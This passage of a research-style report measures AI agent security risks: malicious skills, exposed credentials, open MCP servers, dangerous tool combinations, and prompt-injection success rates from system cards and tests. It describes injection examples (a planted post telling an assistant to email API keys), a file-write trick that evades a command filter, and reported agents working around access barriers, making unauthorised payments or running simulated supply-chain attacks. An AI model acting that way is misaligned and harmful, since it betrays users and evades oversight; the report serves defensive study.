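The count of 157 is a minimum. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, about 2% were attacks that the sandbox had missed. That suggests some 80 more attacks, which would bring the total to about 0.24% of all skills scanned. Another 93% of those rechecked contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test, so what they would do is still unknown.

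Other studies found similar proportions. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills, or 0.5% of their sample. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases in Wild-Skills-150K, a collection drawn from seven registries. That is about 0.27% if the collection holds 150,000 skills, as its name suggests.

These rates can shift abruptly because attackers upload skills in batches. One attacker published 54% of the 157 malicious skills, using a template to imitate well-known brands. Without that attacker, the rate would have been 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise traces most of its 703 malicious skills from the ClawHub registry to a few large campaigns.

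The choice of scanner can change a count even more. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, Skill Security Scan caught 8.7% of malicious skills and SkillScan-Security caught 84%, but 43% of SkillScan-Security's warnings were about harmless skills. A marketplace could report a tenfold rise in detected malware just by changing scanners.

### Keys in configuration files and AI-written code

Users of agents publish credentials too. An MCP configuration file lists the servers an application should start and often how to log in to them. Setup guides for popular servers show users how to paste a key into this file, which some people then upload with the rest of their project. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, counts 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub during 2025.

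GitGuardian tested the secrets and found that 2,117 (8.8%) still worked. Google API keys were the most common working type, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings, which can give direct access to the data. The true share may be higher because GitGuardian cannot automatically test many kinds of credential.

GitGuardian does not say how many configuration files it searched, so the 24,008 figure cannot be turned into a rate per file. It is about one in 1,200 of the 28.6 million new secrets the company found on public GitHub that year. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions, about the previous edition of GitGuardian's report, that a vendor's measurement is not a census. The total depends on which kinds of secret the detectors recognise and how they handle duplicates, and detecting a key does not show that anyone exploited it.

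A published key can remain usable for years. GitGuardian retested credentials of all kinds that worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

GitGuardian also compared commits (saved batches of changes to a project) made with and without Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In 2025, 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author exposed a credential, against 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 exposed credentials per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the rate for people working alone.

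GitGuardian's figures don't quite fit together. If 3.2% of commits exposed a credential, there must have been at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits over the year, but the highest monthly rate was 31. GitGuardian may have counted differently for the two figures, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy. Commit size partly explains the gap between Claude Code and human authors. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits contained about twice as many lines, so each had more room for a mistake. A person made each of these commits, so the figures measure people and their tools together.

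Skills do not stand out from other public code in how often they expose credentials. GitGuardian found at least one hard-coded secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored, while Chen and colleagues found one in 0.6% of skills. However, a repository holds more code in which a secret could appear. The 98,380 skills in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study came from 11,246 repositories, an average of nearly nine skills per repository.

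### From a flawed package to a leak in use

Counting each package once, regardless of how many users it has, could greatly misstate the share of installations that leak credentials. Suppose 3.1% of skills leak. If each leaking skill has a tenth as many users as each of the others, leaking skills account for only 0.3% of installations. If each has ten times as many, they account for 24%.

In a smaller sample that over-represents risky skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues found faults in 35% of skills from repositories that more than 100 GitHub users had starred, and in 46% of the rest. Weighting by popularity might therefore lower the overall rate somewhat. But popular skills can still be dangerous. One that offered cloud backup was downloaded 2,847 times, and its script collected API keys and login files and sent them to an outside server. The download count doesn't measure how many people ran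 the skill with real credentials on their machines.

Most of the flaws also require several further events before anyone loses a key. For a printed key to be stolen, a user has to install the skill, supply a real credential and run the part of the script that prints it. An attacker then has to reach the agent while the key is still in the model's input, and receive the agent's reply. Chen and colleagues arranged the installation, credentials and planted instructions themselves, so their tests don't measure how often such leaks happen to users. Confirmed thefts appear in incident records, which researchers compile separately from package scans.

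Public posts by agents give more direct evidence of exposure in real use. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings formatted like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These strings were already public, but some may be examples or fakes, because a match shows only that a string has the right format.

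## Audits of tool permissions and of data passing between tools

An agent can leak private data even when every tool works as its developer intended. This can happen when tools that are harmless alone become dangerous together and nothing checks whether the user authorised combining them. Researchers have audited public servers and tools for these conditions.

### Three harmless tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides the theft of private data into steps that each need a different kind of tool. One tool brings in text from outside, such as a web page or social media post. Another reads private data, such as a file or chat history. A third sends or publishes text.

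In their example, a user's agent can search a social network, read local files and send email. The user asks for the latest posts about a security conference. An attacker has published a post that mentions the conference and also tells any AI assistant to read a configuration file that holds API keys and email it to the attacker for a "security audit". If the model obeys, it makes three calls, to search the network, read the file and send the email.

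| Tool call | Why the call goes through |
|---|---|
| Search the social network | The user asked for this search |
| Read the configuration file | The file tool may read the user's files |
| Send an email | The mail tool may send from the user's account |

No component checks whether the contents of this file may go to this address. The file tool has no information about where the contents will go, and the mail tool receives text with no record of its origin. Only the model handles all three calls, and the planted text has already misled it.

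Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to two gaps in MCP. Text that one tool returns can influence which tool the model calls next, and the protocol can't limit each tool to the access the current task requires. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) adds that users have no easy way to set boundaries between servers. For example, a weather server that can't query a banking server directly can instruct the agent to do so.

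Approval prompts give the user a chance to stop data theft carried out through a chain of tool calls, but they may show only one call at a time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that each operation in such a chain looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft.

### Servers that anyone can call

If the server behind an agent accepts calls from anyone, an attacker can call it directly without hijacking the agent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for such servers with the search engines Shodan and FOFA. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and received valid replies from 7,973.

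Of these, 3,233 (40.5%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.0%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.5%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account.

Two researchers checked 100 of the 7,973 servers by hand and found only one that was not a real MCP server. This supports the total but not the split between the three groups. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers examined more closely, 32 required no authentication, which suggests that the reported share of open servers is slightly too low. The 1,118 also included 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one service, so the number of distinct services is probably well below 7,973.

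Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a customer database that the company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.5% therefore overstates how many servers expose sensitive data, but the sample doesn't show by how much.

Fixed keys protect less than their 29.0% share might suggest, because some developers leave their keys in published packages. Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in the login process of each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test from start to finish. These few servers all let new applications register automatically, so the result can't be extended to the other 2,309.

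Padilla, an independent researcher who scanned the internet four times in July 2026, reports a much higher figure in *Exposed by Design* (2026), where 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. The paper sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. Only one scan separately recorded whether servers offered tools to callers with no credential, and 106 of 464 (23%) did. The 414 also under-represent protected servers, because Padilla left out those that rejected the scanner's requests.

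Of the 464 servers that answered Padilla's scan on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many were probably short-lived tests, so a scan on another day could find a different mix of servers.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a far lower share of exposed servers. Its scan of 14,353 servers flagged nearly one in ten for settings such as disabled authentication or accepting connections from any network. Only 71% of those flags were correct, which lowers the share to 6.8%. The scan included servers with no remote address, which typically run on the user's own computer. Zhou and colleagues started from addresses already reachable over the internet, where servers are more likely to be open to strangers.

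### Permissions wider than the job

Once a caller is past the login, the damage they can do depends on what the server's own credential allows. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined this for MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. They found 272 such servers among 10,862 in two public collections and retrieved the code of 254.

For each server, the audit compared the database rights requested in the setup instructions with the operations in the code. It sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables. In 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions request a higher level than the code appears to need. The instructions for 47 servers request full control of the database, and the code for 31 of those only reads or adds records. One server's instructions recommend a superuser account, though its code only reads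 three tables of metadata.

These numbers cover the permissions developers request, and a careful company may grant less. The comparison also leaves out queries set only when the server runs, so servers that let the model write its own queries may need wider rights than their code suggests. The 81.5% figure therefore measures how often following the instructions would create excess access, assuming the code contains everything the server does.

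Excess permissions also come from tools that nobody uses. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official MCP server offers over 90 tools, some of which delete files or activity logs. A user who only wants to read proposed code changes typically gets the rest too, because most applications have no easy way to switch tools off. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then call all of them.

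### Counting dangerous combinations

Zhao and colleagues searched 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools, for tools that could fetch outside text, read private data or send it elsewhere. The servers came from two marketplaces and a public list. A language model labelled the tools from their descriptions, and three people reviewed the labels, which left 5,666 candidates. The team then called these from Cursor, a coding application, to check whether they could do what the labels said, and confirmed 1,062 (8.7% of all the tools). The true number may be higher, because about 30% of the servers require accounts with outside services that the team couldn't easily open.

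The confirmed tools belong to 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total, any of which could contribute to a theft. Almost all of these servers supply only one of the three kinds of tool. Just two, or 0.15% of the total, supply all three and would be enough for a theft on their own.

However, most agents use several servers, and the census doesn't record which ones people install together. If a user picked servers from this collection at random, five servers would supply all three kinds of tool about 4% of the time, and ten would about 21% of the time. The true share may well be higher, because real users don't pick at random, and Zhao and colleagues describe web access, local files and email as a typical office set-up.

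The team also built ten chains of popular tools and ran each one ten times with approval prompts switched off. Nine of the chains sent out private data at least once. The tenth, which joined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a music catalogue, never worked, apparently because the tools had too little to do with one another. Agents with identical permissions can also carry very different risks depending on the model. A chain of web, file and email tools repeatedly leaked data with some models but never with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded.

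Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for dangerous combinations of tools within single servers. In one example, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deletion. The second tool checks the text of the command, so an attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a file and then ask the second to run that file.

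Their scanner combines code analysis with language models. On 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025, it produced 27,123 reports of security flaws, 31% of which involved several tools. Most of these reports are unconfirmed. For a firmer estimate, the team drew a random sample of 100 servers, matched to the whole collection by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce every report from the sample in a sandbox.

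They confirmed 19 of the 20 reports about combinations, spread over nine servers. When they ran only the last tool of each chain, none of the 19 effects occurred, so the harm depended on the earlier steps. Nine servers out of 100 is a rate of 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 16%. Loosening the scanner's filters led to eight more confirmed chains that it had missed, but also to many more false alarms.

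Skills can combine in the same way. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, downloaded 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry and searched each for eight abilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. Under these rules, 651 skills were safe alone, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills had a forbidden combination.

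Most of these flags were wrong. A person reviewed a sample of 200, 20 for each forbidden combination, with help from two language models. After weighting for how common each combination is, the researchers judged 18% of the flags valid (confidence interval 11% to 27%). They estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky, assuming that a pair with several flags is no more or less likely to have a valid one than the average suggests. At that rate, ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, about two of them risky.

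How much danger a risky pair adds depends on what else the agent can do. When the researchers made the same harmful request with different skills installed, models complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when they had no skills. An agent that already has a command line may not need a skill to download and run a file.

| Study | Examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,360 MCP servers | One server can fetch outside text, read private data and send it | 0.15% |
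| Zha and colleagues | 100 MCP servers | Tools in one server combine to cause harm in a sandbox | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 211,575 pairs of skills | Two skills that are safe alone have a forbidden combination | about 4% |

The two server studies differ by a factor of 60 mainly because Zha and colleagues count any harm, including file deletion, and accept even chains of only two tools. Zhao and colleagues count only theft that starts with planted text, which takes all three abilities.

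A company can try to block unsafe combinations of tools with rules about where each tool's data may go, but a single wrong rule can leave a path open. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) tested this on 114 real tools from four MCP servers, with rules written by 15 language models. The rules blocked 89% of attacks, yet nine of the 15 rule sets still left at least one way to steal data. If each of 93 rules has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 39%.

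### Default permissions on Amazon's agent platform

On October 8, 2026, the security company Zenity Labs published a demonstration of an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service on which companies run their agents. The German trade site KIberblick's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports that anyone who could chat with one publicly available agent could obtain that agent's cloud credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including its source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys.

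The permission fault was in the default role, the set of rights an agent receives unless its owner chooses something narrower. An agent needs access to its own code and memory, but the default role also gave it access to neighbouring agents' code and memory. Giving each agent a separate, carefully limited set of tools would not have prevented this, because the access came from the platform.

Unit 42 describes a similar fault in AgentCore's default policy, which let an agent download any software image stored in the account. Those images can contain other agents' code and internal files.

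According to KIberblick, the first step of Zenity's attack has been harder since February. Zenity says that Amazon narrowed the default role between June and the end of September. Amazon does not consider the finding a vulnerability, so a count of vendor-acknowledged vulnerabilities would leave it out, even though the effect fits the definition of a cross-tool authorisation failure.

Zenity's test shows that one default setting can create the same weakness for many customers at once, though it was not a failure in ordinary use. Estimating how many customers had this weakness would require knowing how many accounts ran a public agent under the old default role alongside other agents.

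### Borrowed credentials in the logs

Audits count possible failures because actual ones are hard to find afterwards. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was meant only for reports but whose database account had administrative rights. Misleading text in the agent's input caused it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's audit log correctly recorded an administrative operation by a valid account, but it didn't record the server's intended role, so nothing marked the deletion as wrong. When several servers share an account, the log also doesn't show which of them sent the command.

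The monitoring company Datadog had the same difficulty with its own agents. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney explain in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that a log may show that an engineer's token was used to open customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent made the request. An agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's involvement leaves the same kind of entry. Some coding agents can also run code from a project before the developer has typed anything, and later records may attribute that code's actions to the developer.

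Recording everything the model reads and writes can still miss a credential leak. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack in which a malicious skill ran a command that sent an access token to an outsider while the skill was still loading. The model then read the skill and refused to use it, so a log of its input and output would show a successful refusal even though the token had already been sent.

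Datadog records who started a session, which agent requested each action, and whose credential the receiving service accepted. It also built an alert for sessions that contain both a suspicious prompt and sensitive output from a tool. The alert covers only credentials and certain personal details, because agents routinely handle ordinary email addresses. Even a correct alert shows only a possible theft, since proof requires a record of the data reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Datadog sells the monitoring product it describes, and Levine and colleagues give no count of alerts or confirmed failures.

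None of these audits or accounts gives a rate of unauthorised actions per tool call. The scans cover servers and packages, so they include no calls by real users from which to calculate one. A company that runs agents can count its calls, but its logs seldom show which ones the user wanted. In the example of the stolen configuration file, the social network would log a search, the user's computer a file being opened, and the mail provider an email from the account's owner.

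## Controlled tests of how often attacks succeed

Audits show what an attacker could do with an agent's tools, but not how often an attempt would work. To measure that, testers give an agent a realistic task, plant instructions where it will read them, and record how often it carries them out, which is the attack success rate. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Rates in the 2026 cards range from zero to more than 40%, partly because the models differ and partly because testers make different choices about who attacks, how many tries the attacker gets, which safeguards are on and what counts as a success.

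### How testers arrive at a percentage

A test consists of scenarios, each with a user's request, a simulated environment such as a website or mailbox, planted instructions, and a harmful action that counts as a successful attack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes such a test for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic prepared 129 environments that the model never saw in training. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the planted instructions, and a program in each environment checked whether the agent had obeyed them. The red-teamers had ten attempts per environment, or 1,290 in all.

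Testers can count either the attempts that succeeded or the scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The choice matters for the card's results on coding and on computer use, where the agent operates a desktop through its graphical interface. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in both tests, and they succeeded against Opus 5 at almost the same rate, in 0.56% of coding attempts and 0.54% of computer-use attempts. But the successes in coding, about 45 in total, were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, while all 15 in computer use came from one of the 14 scenarios. The rate per attempt estimates the chance that a single planted text will work, while the rate per scenario is closer to the share of tasks that an attacker who keeps trying could turn against the user. The per-scenario rate for computer use is very imprecise, because one success in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true share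 anywhere from almost zero to 34%.

The tester also has to decide whether to attack the model alone or the product that customers use. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, has two layers, and an attack has to get past both. Probes scan whatever a tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on it. A classifier then examines the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones.

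Anthropic ran the browser test in its Claude Cowork product, which always uses at least the probes, so no Cowork customer has the set-up tested "without safeguards". Those results still matter to companies that build their own agents because, as VentureBeat points out, Anthropic's API provides the model without Cowork's safeguards.

### Attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test an agent is to replay a fixed list of attacks, which takes few resources and tests every model on the same text. But developers can train their models against a known list, and its attacks weren't written with the newest model in mind. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can create "a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker instead watches how the agent responds and rewrites the planted text until an attack succeeds.

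Some tests, including Anthropic's coding test, fall between the two. The coding test used Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. Shade had refined its attacks against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios before it attacked Opus 5, so it may have missed weaknesses that only Opus 5 has. In other respects the test was harsher than real life. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that each extra attempt raises their chance of being caught.

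Other developers have also built automated attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, covers specialised automated attacks in scenarios where the goal is to steal data. OpenAI uses an attacking agent called GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, so a good score against GPT-Red partly measures how well a model resists an attacker it has trained against.

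Attacks can succeed far more often when they are repeated. In a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. According to VentureBeat, the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

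### Results for browser agents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Attackers hijacked the model's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. When Anthropic tested the model again for the Opus 5 card, with auto mode as the safeguard, the rate with safeguards fell to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The model was the same, so the drop from about six successes to one must come from the newer safeguards or from chance.

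| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attack attempts succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the two models failed at least once in almost the same number of scenarios. Most of Opus 5's extra failures were repeats in scenarios where it had already failed.

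Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, has no consistent effect on how often attacks succeed. It raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%, but lowered it in the coding test from 17.4% to 7.0%. A company can't assume that a setting that protects a coding agent will also protect a browser agent.

The zeros in the last column attracted the most attention. The technology publication The Decoder based a headline on them, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that the result holds only with auto mode on.

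### What a zero can rule out

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, statisticians set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 129 scenarios, the upper bound is 3/129, or 2.3%. Attackers with ten tries might be able to break as many as one in 43 scenarios like these, because at that rate a test of this size would have a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks.

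Attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at one scenario provide far less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would therefore give a bound that is much too low, at 0.23%. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 3.7% chance, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios.

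The same problem affects a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If only the scenarios were independent, it would be about 4%. The true uncertainty lies between the two.

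This result provides little evidence of how well auto mode works, because auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Without safeguards, attacks on the three models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. That rate is also a small fraction of the 3.70% that Opus 5 alone scored in Anthropic's own browser test, so the choice of scenarios and attacks can change a model's rate by a factor of tens.

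Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts when a second model reviewed risky commands, and in 19.03% when the agent had full access. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them less effective against OpenAI's model. However, Anthropic paid for the comparison and chose to publish it, and the testers left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser extension. OpenAI has updated its reviewing model since the test.

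An upper bound on how often attacks succeed applies only to scenarios like the ones tested. In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched Cowork, the security company PromptArmor found a way to steal a user's files with an instruction hidden in a document disguised as a skill. According to VentureBeat, the stolen data left through Anthropic's own web address, which Cowork's sandbox allowed. More trials on other routes would not have revealed this one.

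### Gray Swan's competition and repeated tries

Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a company can hire. Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Participants tried to make leading models steal data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The organisers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, all of which had worked well across several models.

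The benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, written by competition participants who adapted to the models they were targeting. None of them refined an attack against Opus 5, and they might succeed more often if they could. Participants did attack Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts it at a disadvantage, so Anthropic advises against comparing its score with the others.

The card gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance on one attempt would grow to 3.0% over 15 attempts (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The measured figure for Opus 5 is 2.0%.

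| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured figures are lower than predicted because successful attacks cluster in a few weak scenarios, as in NIST's hijacking tests. Rounding could explain some of the gap for Opus 5, but not all of it, because the predicted figure would be 2.2% even if the true rate were 0.15%.

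Attacks succeeded more often against the other models than against Anthropic's. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best of the other models, and 43.9% of the time against the weakest version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

Scores from different system cards don't belong in one ranking because the test conditions differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a later edition of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. On that edition GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% in Anthropic's card. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% with safeguards. That score isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Opus 5 took an easier test without safeguards.

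### What each developer publishes

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Its cards break down the results by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards. The Opus 4.8 card also reported a week-long bounty in which outside red-teamers attacked the live model. The Opus 5 card came out before the equivalent bounty was ready.

In spring 2026 OpenAI published a single prompt injection score, which measures robustness to known attacks that arrive through "connectors" to other services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

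TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results that OpenAI added to an existing card in August. The results showed few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September, adds the Gray Swan results and reports 99.79% robustness to GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

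Models in the same family can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, so customers need the figure for the exact model they use.

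Google claimed better resistance to prompt injection in its launch material for Gemini 3 but gave no attack success rate. Meta tested its defence software, LlamaFirewall, on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, where it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. This result doesn't show how any particular Meta product would perform.

New models also come out faster than comparisons between them, so the results for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra already describe earlier generations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same month.

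### People as the last safeguard

When planted instructions have misled a model, an approval prompt may be the last chance to stop the action. Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous actions at this step with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

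Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The testers also became less careful as they worked, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
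| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People added very little to the classifier, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers worked in someone else's environment and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also ran the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the study, even though a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

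Auto mode's 11% miss rate in this experiment is consistent with its zeros in the injection tests, because here the dangerous command was already on the screen, whereas an injection first has to get past the probes and the model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a similar way by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

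### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody has planted malicious instructions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The instructions were ambiguous, some files or accounts resembled others, and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the agents with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Customers get the policy by default.

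| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised payments by the older model but did not reduce Astra's data leaks. This may be because a payment is an obvious point to stop and ask, while an agent that attaches the wrong file may not identify that as a disclosure.

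In another OpenAI test, each run began just after the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI describes most of these situations as low-stakes, and it switched off safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. The percentages don't measure how often agents meet such barriers.

In UK AI Security Institute tests on the live internet, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. A run is a whole task and can include many tool calls, so the rate per tool call would be much lower.

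The institute has also run simulations that touched no real systems. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. A supply-chain attack delivers harmful code through software that its victims trust and install. The 29.2% rate is higher than the 8.2% from the live tests, but the scenarios differed, so the gap doesn't show that agents behave better on the real internet.

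### From a test result to a rate in use

None of these percentages measures how often deployed agents are compromised, because the testers choose how many attacks to run. If Anthropic doubled the number of scenarios in its browser test, it would record about twice as many hijackings, but its customers would be at no greater risk.

Measured success rates also depend on how good the tester's attacks are. Professional red-teamers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in nearly a third of attempts, while the ordinary planted text in the 5,200 web-page trials rarely worked even on small models. In tests without an attacker, the results depend on how difficult the tester makes the tasks. OpenAI made its workplace scenarios deliberately confusing, and an agent that mostly books meeting rooms will seldom face anything like them.

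Even so, controlled tests can estimate the chance that an agent follows planted instructions once it has read them and that the action then goes through, which scans and audits can't. If an agent reads planted instructions in one session out of 1,000, as in the retailer example, and the attacks are as good as those of Anthropic's red-teamers, Opus 4.8's unprotected rate of 31.5% means one hijacking in about 3,200 sessions, and Opus 5's rate of 3.7% means one in 27,000. If real attackers are less skilled than the red-teamers, the true hijacking rates will be lower, so a demanding test can provide a rough ceiling once someone has measured exposure.

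Tests are also the best way to see whether agents are becoming harder to hijack, because the same attacks can be run against different models. In the 129 browser environments, the attacks' success rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Opus 5. But it rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for the later Mythos 5.

Comparisons across different tests can be badly misleading. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with them. Opus 4.8 later faced human professionals in different environments, so its 31.5% rate doesn't mean it was four times as easy to hijack.

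Long series of comparable results are rare because developers retire tests that their models almost always pass. Anthropic has dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI has dropped its connectors test. A new test can extend a series only if the developer also runs older models on it, as Anthropic did when it ran Opus 4.8 on the Opus 5 tests.

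## Records from agents in daily use

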